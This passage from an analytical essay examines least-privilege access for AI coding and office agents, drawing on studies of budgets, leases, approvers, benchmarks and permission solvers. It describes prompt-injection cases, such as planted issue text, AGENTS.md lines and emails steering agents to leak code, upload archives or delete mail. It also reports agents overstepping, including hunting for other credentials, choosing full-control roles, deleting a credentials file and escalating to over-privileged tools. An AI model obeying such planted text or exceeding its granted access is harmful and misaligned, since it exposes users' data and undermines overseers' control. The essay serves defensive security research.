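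The other is the quality of the results. A system that chooses what to examine next can learn more from less data. For example, researchers who check a trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the observations that a fixed-size trial needs. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent never has to do worse than a tool, because it can decline to act and so behave as a tool whenever acting wouldn't help. The proof assumes the agent has had enough experience to learn when to hold back.

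Applied to permissions, the proof would imply that an agent with access to all 18 systems can do at least as well as an agent with access to six, since it can ignore the other 12. That may be true of its success at the task, but it leaves out the risk that an attacker will exploit the permissions the agent ignores. The Invariant Labs demonstration relied on this kind of unneeded access.

Gwern's essay discusses freedom to act but not permissions, which are a separate matter. A system can be free to choose its own steps inside a sandbox that holds very little, or have no such freedom and still run with an administrator's password. The essay therefore supports the claim that owners who restrict their systems will come under pressure to stop. The outage supports a different claim, that for some work nobody can define permissions in advance that are both narrow and sure to be sufficient.

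Either claim can be true without the other. A company might be able to write a narrow grant but skip it because a rival has already shipped. Or nobody might be able to write a narrow grant in advance for some job, and a bank might still refuse to give an agent broad access because one leak would cost more than the agent could ever earn. Gwern allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". The essay also lists Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* for the opposite view, that narrower systems will win economically. Experiments on agents can test the feasibility claim, but testing the incentive claim takes evidence about what companies do and what their mistakes cost them.

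### How far the outage example reaches

The outage shows that some valuable work needs access nobody can list in advance, but not that most of it does. Nobody can work out the proportion from job titles either, because one job often contains both kinds of work. At Cloudflare, the team can write the access grant for the nightly ledger comparison months ahead, but it can't list in advance what access somebody will need to find out why the figures don't match.

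In the outage, the agent needs only read access while it searches, because every entry in the table is something to read. Once it has found the missing index, it needs permission to make one change to one database, and the owner can then specify that permission exactly. For some faults, an investigator must restart a service or add extra logging to find the cause, and we would need evidence from real debugging to know how common those faults are. Wide read access also has its own dangers, particularly if the agent can send messages to the outside world.

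Finally, an agent that needs six systems in an afternoon doesn't need all six at once. It could give up access to the code repository, the build records and the release log before opening anything related to the database, although it would still remember what it had read. At any moment it would have access to three of the 18 systems. Nobody would have to predict the whole path, but a person or a piece of software would have to decide at each step whether the agent's request for the next three systems was reasonable.

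## The case for starting narrow and widening access on request

People who hold the middle view think nobody has to predict which systems an agent will need in a case like the checkout outage, as long as someone can judge each request when it comes. Whoever judges a request knows more than the owner did at the start. For example, by the time the agent asks for the history of database changes, it can point to the slow queries in the log.

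Starting narrow and widening access on request replaces one hard prediction about what access the agent will need with a series of smaller decisions. It works only if the approver makes those decisions well. Refusing a request needlessly stops the work, while approving every request gradually gives the agent full access.

Surapani and colleagues propose checking each tool call as the agent makes it and issuing the credential for that call only then. The agent needs some credential before it can ask for one, so they use a first credential that only proves which program is asking and a second that permits the action. The first must not open anything else, or it could give the agent broad access by itself.

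Cloudflare's Agent Access Model forbids any widening of access during a run. Two designs from 2026 allow it but restrain requests in different ways. One charges for access, and the other revokes it when a piece of work is finished.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues published the priced version in October 2026 under the name "elastic least privilege". It has five parts:

- The *baseline* is the small amount of access the agent always has, at no charge.
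- The *envelope* is the owner's outer limit, as before, and only a change of policy can extend it.
- The *ceiling* is a list of combinations that no agent may ever hold, whatever its owner would pay. The organisation's security staff write it.
- A *lease* is a permission above the baseline that expires after a set time.
- The *budget* is a stock of units. The agent spends from it for every minute it holds anything above the baseline, and it refills steadily.

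A separate program, the issuer, keeps the accounts and hands out short-lived credentials. The model can request access and give it back early, but it cannot override the issuer's decisions.

The most important rule in the ceiling is that an agent may have any two of the following, but not all three: text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to change things or send them out. The agent in the Invariant Labs demonstration had all three. The issuer also counts what the agent held earlier in the session, because private data the model has read stays in its context after the permission expires.

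The price per minute depends on how powerful the permissions are and how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

cost per minute = (sum of the weights of permissions held above the baseline) × 1/(1 − *φ*)

Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3, and administering (changing settings or permissions) 9. The closeness *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination that the session would contain if the issuer granted the request. With one ingredient out of three, *φ* is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, *φ* is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3. With all three, the multiplier would be infinite, and the issuer refuses the request without doing the calculation.

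| Cost per minute of one permission | No ingredients | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | Refused |
| Write | 3 | 4.5 | 9 | Refused |
| Administer | 9 | 13.5 | 27 | Refused |

The multiplier applies to every permission the agent holds above its baseline, so adding a new one can raise the charge for the old ones. An agent therefore can't reduce the charge by splitting a dangerous combination into small requests. Frequent requests also add a surcharge, which fades over time. More powerful permissions expire sooner. In the paper's example, read access lasts an hour and write access lasts 20 minutes; by the same formula, admin access would last under seven minutes.

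### The failing build, with prices

Parkinson and colleagues work through the example of an agent sent to fix a failing build. The user owns one public repository and 48 private ones, and contributes to another public repository. The agent's baseline access lets it read the issues on both public repositories. Anyone can write those issues, so the session contains untrusted text from the start. The budget holds up to 600 units and refills at five units a minute.

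Reading the code in the user's public repository uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing it uses (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, because writing to a public repository adds a second ingredient, which raises the multiplier to 3.

The agent in the example starts with read access only. It finds the fault after six minutes, having spent 9 units, and asks for write access. The surcharge brings the rate to about 14 units a minute. The agent works for six more minutes, spends another 84 units, and then gives up both permissions, for a total of 93 units. If it had asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have spent 240 units and held write access more than three times as long.

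In a second example, the agent is summarising issues when it reads a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. It requests one private repository a minute. Access to the first uses 3.5 units of the budget a minute, but by the eighth, surcharges have raised the total to 49.3 units a minute. The budget is too small for a ninth, so the issuer refers that request to the owner and adds the agent's next 21 requests to the same message. The owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories in the middle of an issue summary, which should look odd. The budget runs out soon afterwards, and the agent loses access to all eight repositories.

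The attacker still gets the agent to open eight private repositories, but their contents stay private because the ceiling leads the issuer to refuse both of the agent's requests to open a pull request. The issuer refuses the second request even though the eight permissions are gone, because the session still counts as holding sensitive data. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits exposure but not harm, since a leak takes only seconds. They would put anything irreversible under the ceiling or require approval for every use.

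At the same rates, an agent that asked to read all 18 systems at once during the checkout outage would use 18 units a minute before any multiplier or surcharge, and would empty a full budget in about 46 minutes even with the refill. An agent that held access to three systems at a time, for ten minutes per suspected cause, would use 60 units to reach the missing index. The owner still has to set an envelope, but it can be wide because the agent holds only a fraction of that access at any time. A cause that nobody had thought of could still lie outside the envelope.

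### What nobody has tested yet

Parkinson and colleagues took the figures in their examples from a short simulation, with settings chosen to make the mechanism visible. No language model has worked under the scheme, and they call it an open question how well it would work in practice, in particular whether agents would respond to prices at all.

The idea of limiting access with a risk budget is older than agents. In 2004 a report for the US intelligence community by JASON, a group of scientific advisers, proposed risk tokens. One token would represent the risk of an average person with Secret clearance reading one document on a screen for a day. Designers of later schemes worried that budgeting would burden employees, and that people would use up their remaining tokens before each period ended. Software can compare how many tokens each option requires without getting tired. But employees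 had a reason to use fewer tokens, because heavy use could lead to an audit. The threat of an audit doesn't deter a model, so the issuer has to enforce the budget.

The ceiling, the leases and the budget limit an agent's access whatever the model does, even if it ignores the prices, provided that every route to the resources runs through the issuer. Parkinson and colleagues consider this the most demanding of their assumptions, because tool servers often keep their own credentials. But agents that ignored the prices would ask for too much, run out of budget and send their owners more requests to judge.

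The ceiling also blocks some legitimate work. A developer may want an agent to read public bug reports, take a fix from a private repository and publish it in a public one, which uses all three ingredients. A fresh session doesn't help if it needs the same three. The owner must make an exception or have a trusted process clean the private material before a second agent receives it.

### PORTICO: access that ends with the subtask

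Researchers have tested the other design, but only on small tasks. *Lingering Authority* describes PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools. Igor Santos-Grueiro of the International University of La Rioja built it to remove access once the reason for granting it no longer applies.

In the main example, a developer asks an agent to add an optional time limit to one file, `api.py`, and carry the change through to a second, `serialization.py`. At first the agent can use only the first file and its tests. When the change reaches the second file, the agent asks for access to it. PORTICO finds a rule that allows this and issues temporary handles, references that work only for that file and that part of the task. The handles stop working once the tests pass. If the agent tries one again, PORTICO blocks the attempt before it affects the file.

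The agent cannot extend its own access by claiming it still has work to do. PORTICO acts on trusted events, such as the result of a test it ran itself or a person's approval, and treats the model's statements only as requests.

Santos-Grueiro ran 37 small coding tasks five times each with the model Qwen3-Coder 30B. Many of the tasks needed access the agent didn't start with.

| Access given to the agent | Tasks completed | Runs that stayed within the task's scope |
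|---|---|---|
| Narrow starting access only | 21% | 100% |
| Narrow start, with grants on request (PORTICO) | 87% | 100% |
| A fixed allow-list | 97% | 92% |
| Everything | 97% | 92% |

The rise in completion from 21% to 87% is good evidence that requests can recover most of the work a narrow start blocks. Completion was still about ten points lower than with the fixed allow-list. Some grants were too narrow, some tasks lacked a request option the agent needed, and some failures were the model's own.

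To isolate the effect of taking access away, Santos-Grueiro built a second version of PORTICO that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed ten out of ten runs. When the agent then tried to reread a file after the subtask had closed, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. In a further test with forbidden writes, PORTICO stopped six out of six and the other version stopped none. These results confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often an agent in ordinary use would misuse access left over from earlier work.

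Withdrawing access can also cause tasks to fail. In a supplementary test on real Python projects, with 42 combinations of task and model, agents succeeded in 31 under PORTICO and in all 42 when they kept their grants. Sometimes PORTICO closed a subtask too early and left no approved way to reopen it, and sometimes the agent didn't request access again.

A more basic limit on the experiment as evidence about open-ended work is that someone had to plan the agent's access in advance. Before each task, they wrote a contract listing the starting access, the extra files the agent might request and the events that would end each grant. A request could only activate a rule already in the contract, so the agent in the example got `serialization.py` because the contract's writer had foreseen that it might need it. The experiment also used the same contract to enforce access and to score the agent,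 so a perfect record for staying in scope is partly true by definition. The study did not measure how long the contracts took to write.

PORTICO therefore supports half of the middle view, that agents can begin with little access, ask for more and lose it again while still finishing most of their tasks. A person or another model has to decide on requests that nobody foresaw, because rules can't cover them.

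### People as approvers

The most common arrangement has been to ask the user for permission. There is strong evidence that people judge these requests badly, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the share was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

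Most permission prompts concern routine commands that should be approved, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test how people respond to dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command could not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. A classifier, a model that sorts commands into safe and unsafe, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and missed six that testers had refused.

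People also got worse as they answered more prompts, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more. This matters especially for long tasks, where an agent that widens its access step by step produces many requests.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no project of their own to lose. Developers protecting their own machines might check more carefully. Anthropic was also arguing for its own classifier. But independent research found similar behavior. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often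 than the rest, so knowing about the danger evidently isn't enough to make developers review actions closely.

Many users turn off some or all prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of *Claude Code* users had either told the program not to ask again about shell commands or used the mode that skips all checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of the 290 reports it analysed partly to failures of user review, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without prompts. Some prompts also don't give users enough information to answer sensibly. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

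*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by a researcher named Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants had written themselves stopped less overreach than approving each action or leaving the decision to a model, even though users might be expected to do better by writing rules once, when they have time to think. People explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred. From their own interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired. A system that widened an agent's baseline access whenever its owner kept saying yes could make that mistake.

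People seem to pay more attention to bigger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they spotted a danger. Still, the difference gives some support to how elastic least privilege groups requests, since an owner would answer one request covering 22 repositories instead of 22 separate requests. Parkinson and colleagues add that the issuer should write the explanation the owner reads, because a hijacked agent would write a misleading one. They propose a study of whether such summaries help, but nobody has run it yet.

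### A model as approver

Anthropic responded by taking most of the decisions away from the user. In auto mode, Claude Code reads files and edits the project it is working on without asking for approval. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, goes to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might affect its decision, or the material the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

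The classifier applies something close to the principle of least privilege to intentions. It treats anything the agent does beyond what the user asked for as unauthorised until the user agrees. In one case from Anthropic's records, an agent hit a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials that might work. The classifier's rules forbid this because the user hadn't offered those credentials, though a human engineer might call it resourceful.

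In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. At that rate, an agent making 500 calls would face about two mistaken refusals, which it can usually work around. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

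*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version on deliberately ambiguous requests. Most of the actions that went too far got through, including some file edits that the classifier never examined. The paper stresses that these requests were much harder than ordinary use and that the result is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

Such classifiers judge a command by its text, which may reveal little about its effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, instead ran each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and showed its effects to a model that decided whether to approve it. This cut harmful outcomes on one benchmark to 6.7%, compared with at least 14.8% for six existing systems.

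Claude Code now starts in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The commercial reason is that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, a figure Vorwerck (2026) reports for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, started an agent at ten in the evening and found three finished pull requests in the morning, though no one would have been awake to approve its commands.

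The same customers keep some decisions for themselves. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, goes back to checking every action by hand when a session can change production systems. Anthropic recommends this for high-stakes changes, even though its study found that people catch few dangerous commands. The recommendation is consistent with that finding if people choose a few moments to concentrate, but no one has measured how many dangerous commands they catch when they work this way.

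Auto mode shows that software can answer a long series of requests quickly and, on clearly dangerous ones, far better than tired people. A system of leases would need such an approver for the requests that its rules don't cover. But auto mode doesn't show that an agent can work for hours with narrow access, because it decides whether an action may go ahead and leaves credentials on the machine where the agent runs. The agent that went looking for other logins could do so because they were within reach. Anthropic also offers a sandbox, but says it takes a lot of work to maintain, since each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

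### Whether agents ask for more than they need

An approver's job is easier if the agent asks only for the access its task requires. Anthropic records a case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. A classifier stopped it. A busy user might not have noticed the problem, because the role would also have given access to the billing information.

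Yang, Bu and colleagues measured this tendency in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) using ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 scenarios. In each scenario, the agent has a task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete it. Three tools have modest privileges and three have more than the task needs. For example, to answer a question about a calendar, an agent could use a tool that reads the calendar or one that opens the user's whole workspace, including email. The agent has up to five turns, and the lower-privilege tools sometimes fail because of a temporary fault, such as a lost connection, that more privilege would not fix.

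Six of the 11 models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 all stayed below 10%, and stronger successors to the best of these have since come out. The overall result therefore reflects which model an owner picks more than how agents behave in general.

The timing of the choices is more worrying for long tasks. GPT-5.2 picked a powerful tool first in only five scenarios, but it picked one in 13 after one modest tool had failed and in 35 after two had. The errors had nothing to do with permissions, and a third modest tool was still available after two failures, though trying something different at that point is defensible. Such errors are common in long jobs. Many models also chose excess privilege more often than usual on infrastructure tasks, the category closest to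 the checkout outage. DeepSeek-v3.2 did so in 46.4% of them.

Ordinary safety training didn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. Both became much better at refusing, but on ToolPrivBench, where lower scores are better, one improved only slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other got worse, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at the choice of tools brought Qwen3-8B down to 27%. An instruction to prefer tools with less access helped less, and its effect weakened once tools began to fail.

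In ToolPrivBench, all six tools are available from the start, so it measures which tools agents choose when they don't have to request access. Agents might be more restrained if they had to request each powerful tool, or if each one had a visible price. Parkinson and colleagues suggest using the same benchmark to test this.

A training study from Purdue University Northwest reached much lower figures with a small model. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, gave Qwen3.5-4B 1,500 practice tasks that used a command line and simulated online services. A program checked each action before and after it ran, and scored it on six kinds of authority:

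- changing data;
- running code;
- reaching outside the environment;
- reading secrets;
- affecting many things at once;
- leaving lasting changes.

Each task came with a reviewed estimate of how much of each kind of powerful action was enough. Training rewarded the model for finishing the task and penalised it for exceeding the estimate, so it gained nothing by avoiding powerful actions that the task needed.

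On 500 tasks held back from training, the share of attempts with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. The share that finished correctly without excess authority rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. The second result matters as much as the first, because a model could avoid excess authority by doing nothing.

The published results somewhat overstate the method's benefit. Tu and Tu generated the tasks from templates with clearly defined answers, so the tasks are tidier than work in a real company. They also trained the model three times from different random starting points and reported the best run. On a smaller set of 206 tasks, the three runs scored about 86%, 98% and 86% for safe completion. All three beat the untrained model's 62%, but the typical gain was much smaller than the published one. Those 206 tasks were also among the 500 used for the final result, which gives the chosen run a further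 advantage.

The restraint also did not carry over to ToolPrivBench by itself. Under the benchmark's standard instructions, the trained model chose excess privilege in 45.0% of scenarios, compared with 45.2% before training. After Tu and Tu trained it on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on the benchmark's style, the figure fell to 38.1%, and adding an explicit instruction to use the least privilege lowered it to 26.7%. They recommend using such training in addition to sandboxes and permission checks, not as a substitute. A model that has learned to ask for little access in a familiar setting may still ask for too much in an unfamiliar one, such as when debugging a system it has never seen.

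## Can the access a task needs be known before it starts?

Optimists and sceptics disagree about whether an owner can know beforehand what access a task needs, partly because two questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether a small grant of access would be enough for the task, and the second is whether anyone could write that grant before the agent starts. There is plenty of evidence that small grants can be enough, but it is easy to mistake this for evidence that people can predict what a task will need.

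### What people use of the access they hold

Both sides can cite the two figures on unused access given earlier: accounts in one analysis of cloud systems used 1% of their permissions, and 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Parkinson and colleagues take the 1% from a March 2023 Microsoft blog post, which reported findings from the company's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*. The post also announced new identity-security features, so Microsoft had a commercial reason to publicise a striking number. The 99.8% comes from an academic paper, *Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows*, which Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2022.

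If an account holds 1,000 permissions and used ten of them last year, a grant a hundredth of the size would have been enough for that year. The owner can write a narrow grant today if the account uses the same ten every year, but last year's record is little help if the ten change with every job. The 1% figure fits either case, because it measures how many permissions accounts used, not whether they kept using the same ones.

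The workflow figure is harder for sceptics to explain. A workflow's author writes its steps down beforehand, so anyone who read the file could work out most of the access it needs. Nearly all the workflows still had too much access, so unforeseeable work can't be the main reason. A likelier reason is that excess access caused the authors no trouble, so they had no reason to trim it. A sceptic could still reply that people who don't write narrow grants for fixed scripts are unlikely to write them for agents, but this prediction about people's habits is weaker if software can write the grants for them.

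### Removing a permission and running the task again

The most direct way to find out whether a task needs a permission is to remove the permission and run the task again. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to catch attacks planted in instruction files such as AGENTS.md.

In one example, a developer asks an agent to rename the function `calculateTotal` to `calculate_total`. An attacker has added a line to the instruction file telling the agent to upload an archive to an outside machine first. The upload requires three permissions: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the machine. The system runs the task once with all three permissions, then three more times from the same starting point, each time with one of them removed. The malicious line stays in the file throughout, so only the agent's access changes. If the renamed function passes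 its tests both with and without a permission, the task didn't need that permission, and the system flags the file.

Aletheia flagged all 314 files that contained attacks and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average. However, Shi and colleagues used the same renaming task for every file. The experiment is good evidence for a claim few people would dispute, that a small grant of access is enough for renaming a function.

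Knowing what access one task needed also does little to predict what the next will need. An agent needs permission to upload files when it publishes a release, but not when it does a rename. Shi and colleagues suspect that this caused some of their false alarms, since a file may contain a request for access that other work in the project needs.

The method also requires a finished run and a way to check the outcome. That is a small burden for the nightly ledger job, because one round of trials can narrow the grant for every later night, much as Silverlock's log reviews would. For the checkout outage, the owner could test which permissions were unnecessary only after the agent had found the missing index, when nobody would need the grant any more.

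Even after a successful run, removing permissions one at a time doesn't reveal the smallest set of permissions the task needs. Suppose an agent has two interchangeable editing tools. The task succeeds if either one is removed but fails if both are. With 15 permissions, testing each one separately takes 16 runs, while trying every combination would take 32,768. A failed run also doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, since the agent may have chosen a bad plan or run out of turns.

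### Predicting access from the request alone

Removal tests show which access a task needed only after the task is done. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests whether software can predict that access from the text of a task. Noyan created 600 office tasks for an invented software company with six departments. A language model wrote the requests as employees might send them. In a separate step, a model labelled each request with the fewest permissions it needed, from a list of 15 that included reading the code repository, querying the database and sending email outside the company. Most tasks needed two to four permissions.

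Noyan found some evidence about whether access needs can be predicted while building the dataset, before training anything. Each department had a maximum grant based on the company's written policy. In the first set of requests, there were 46 cases in which a plausible task needed access beyond its department's maximum. For instance, engineers received email from outside the company but couldn't read it, because only departments that regularly wrote to outsiders had permission to read email. After Noyan revised the policy and the grants and generated the requests again, three such cases remained. Someone working from job descriptions had missed ordinary needs, but one round of examples revealed most of them.

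People also found individual tasks hard to judge. An expert labelled 60 of the tasks without seeing the model's answers, and the expert and the model disagreed about at least one permission in 20 of them. When the expert reviewed these 20 tasks, the model was right in ten and the expert in eight, with two unclear. The expert, though careful and able to consult the company's policy, had therefore made a mistake on about one task in six.

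Noyan then trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* compares this model with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general model that saw six worked examples, and with a simple method based on word counts.

| Predictor | Tasks denied a permission they needed | Tasks given a permission they didn't need |
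|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 43% | 33% |
| RoBERTa-large | 21% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 42% |

The two language models had almost the same overall accuracy, with macro-F1 scores of 0.881 and 0.886. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and needless permissions. The small model refused too many permissions, while Claude Haiku granted too many.

Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for using such a predictor to block access in a real company. The predictor had to deny needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks, and at least 90% of the permissions it granted had to be correct, averaged across the 15 types. No setting of either model met both conditions. At its most permissive setting, Claude Haiku still denied a needed permission in 10% of tasks, and only about 70% of the permissions it granted were correct.

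The predictions would still remove a lot of risk. With permissions weighted by how dangerous they are, the small model and the department limits together removed 84.4% of the access that an agent with all 15 permissions would have had, compared with 27.9% for department limits alone. This measure counts every withheld permission as a gain, even if the task needed it, so it makes a strict predictor look better than it is. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that access based on the task can be much narrower than access based on the role.

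The remaining wrongful refusals were spread over 12 of the 15 permissions, so they would be hard to remove with a few special rules. The needless grants were more concentrated, with a quarter of them being permission to read the database. Noyan blames the permission itself, which covers both harmless tables and sensitive records. Splitting it would let the predictor grant access to one without the other.

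These results probably overstate how well prediction would work in a real company. The test tasks came from the same six invented departments as the training tasks. A model wrote all the tasks, so they lack the unspoken context of real messages. No agent carried out the tasks, so "needed" means only that the label lists a permission, and an agent doing the work might have needed different ones.

The design also assumes that a task's needs don't grow once it has begun. Noyan acknowledges that this fails for debugging. An agent investigating an incident may seem to need only the ticket system, but the ticket may show that it must also read a repository, and it may then have to run code to reproduce the bug. Because the predictor uses only the opening request, it must either grant too little access to finish the task or grant nearly as much as the department's maximum. Noyan argues that the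 owner can usually still remove some access, such as permission to post in the company's chat.

For office tasks like these, software can write an access grant that is much narrower than normal practice and sufficient for about four tasks in five. Such a grant is a good starting point if the owner lets the agent ask for more access, but it fails too often for an owner who wants to set access once and leave the agent unattended.

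### Predicting access after a look at the files

A predictor might do better if it could look around before deciding. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* with AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic command-line tasks. The model receives the instruction and the environment the agent will work in, then writes a policy specifying which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct answers, and programs check whether the agent's task can be completed under the policy and whether an attack succeeds.

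Leading models often left out files that the work depended on and, in the same policy, included files that it never touched, some of them sensitive. Omissions are easy to make because a command that appears to need one script may also need the program that interprets it and a settings file nobody mentioned. Telling the model to be more generous or more careful is unlikely to fix the problem, since granting more access would include more needless files and granting less would leave out more necessary ones.

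Giving the models more time to reason didn't help either. It made each model's usual error more consistent. Models that tended to grant too much access did so more reliably, and strict models kept writing policies that made the task fail.

Yan and colleagues think models struggle to write the whole policy at once because they have to find everything the task needs while also rejecting everything it doesn't. They instead have the model first simulate the task step by step and draft a broad policy covering any access it might use. The model then checks, for each entry, whether something in the task requires that access and how sensitive the file is. For models that had been too strict, this raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8%. Attacks succeeded less often with every model tested.

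A better procedure helped without any new information, so some of the original errors were avoidable. But the procedure depends on rehearsal, and a model can rehearse only the steps it can predict. It can work out that running the tests will involve the settings file, but not what it would find in the logs of a failing checkout.

### What requests leave out

When owners leave details out of their requests, the access a task needs is harder to predict. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a user asking four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files: two project files, two junk files, and `.env.old`, a backup of login credentials. The agents should have deleted only the junk, but three of the four also deleted the credentials. The right grant was permission to delete only the two junk files. Anyone who knew the folder could have written that grant quickly, but someone who had looked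 closely enough to write it could have deleted the files in the same time.

Researchers have measured the effect of vague wording on a larger scale, using 69 kinds of task in deploying and running software. They kept the system and the correct action the same and varied how clearly the request conveyed the goal, the target and the damage a mistake could do. Across 2,208 request versions, five pairings of agent and model crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Agents did much worse when the target was unclear, and hints that an action could have wide effects hardly discouraged them from taking it.

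The researchers designed these requests to probe a weakness, so the rates don't apply to everyday use. But software that writes a grant from an unclear request has to infer the target, just as the agent does. If it infers the wrong one, the harness will enforce the wrong limits. The software could prompt the owner to clarify first, and for the untidy folder one question would probably be enough.

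### Working out access from a plan

Once an agent has decided which tools it will call, finding the permissions is a much easier problem. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, solve it without asking a language model to judge what is necessary. Their system covers online services such as Gmail, Slack and Google Calendar, which publish lists of the operations that each permission allows. It works as follows:

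1. The agent submits a plan of the tool calls it intends to make.
2. MiniScope looks up which permissions the service would accept for each call.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of permissions that covers every call, where a permission costs more the more operations it allows.
4. The user approves any permissions the agent doesn't already hold, and MiniScope blocks calls that fall outside them.

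Let *x*ᵥ be 1 if the solver picks permission *v* and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises the total of cost(*v*) × *x*ᵥ while picking at least one suitable permission for every call in the plan.

Choosing the narrowest permission for each call separately can grant more access than choosing permissions for all the calls together. Suppose the first call accepts a permission that allows three operations, the second accepts one that allows four, and both accept a third permission that allows five. The two narrower permissions add up to seven operations, so the solver chooses the third. Operations commonly accept more than one permission, as 24 of the 37 in Google Calendar do.

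Zhu and colleagues also gave language models the plan and the full list of permissions and asked them to choose. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, matched the solver in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models matched it in 20% to 34%. MiniScope was certain to score highest because the solver's answer was the standard for the comparison, but the result shows that language models make mistakes on a problem ordinary software can solve exactly. MiniScope added only 1% to 6% to the running time.

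The solver also found excess access in products already in use. Six of the "connectors" that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services requested more access than their tools needed. Each connector has a fixed set of tools, so its makers could have worked out the necessary permissions in advance.

| Connector | Operations its permissions allowed | Operations the smallest sufficient set allowed |
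|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, only offered features for reading email, but it also had permission to change and delete it. As with the GitHub workflows, the access it needed was predictable, but it was still given too much.

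MiniScope shows that the hard part is foreseeing a task's steps, because once they are known, a solver can find the access they require in a fraction of a second. An agent asked to move a meeting and email the guests can plan every step at the start. When investigating the outage, it has to write a new plan each time it rules out a suspected cause, and the solver then finds the fewest permissions to add to those the agent already has. Zhu and colleagues measured how small the permissions were for a given plan, but not how often the first plan was complete.

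Each new plan may also need the user's approval. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to approve something for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Because the agent writes the plan, planted text can affect it. If an email tells the agent to delete the message after replying, the solver will compute the smallest permission that allows deletion. The user then has to notice that the agent shouldn't be deleting anything.

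### When no single grant is the smallest

The argument so far has assumed that there is one smallest grant for a given set of steps. Xin Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked this assumption against the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. One grant is clearly smaller than another if it allows only some of the other's operations. But two grants can each be just enough for a task while each allows operations the other doesn't.

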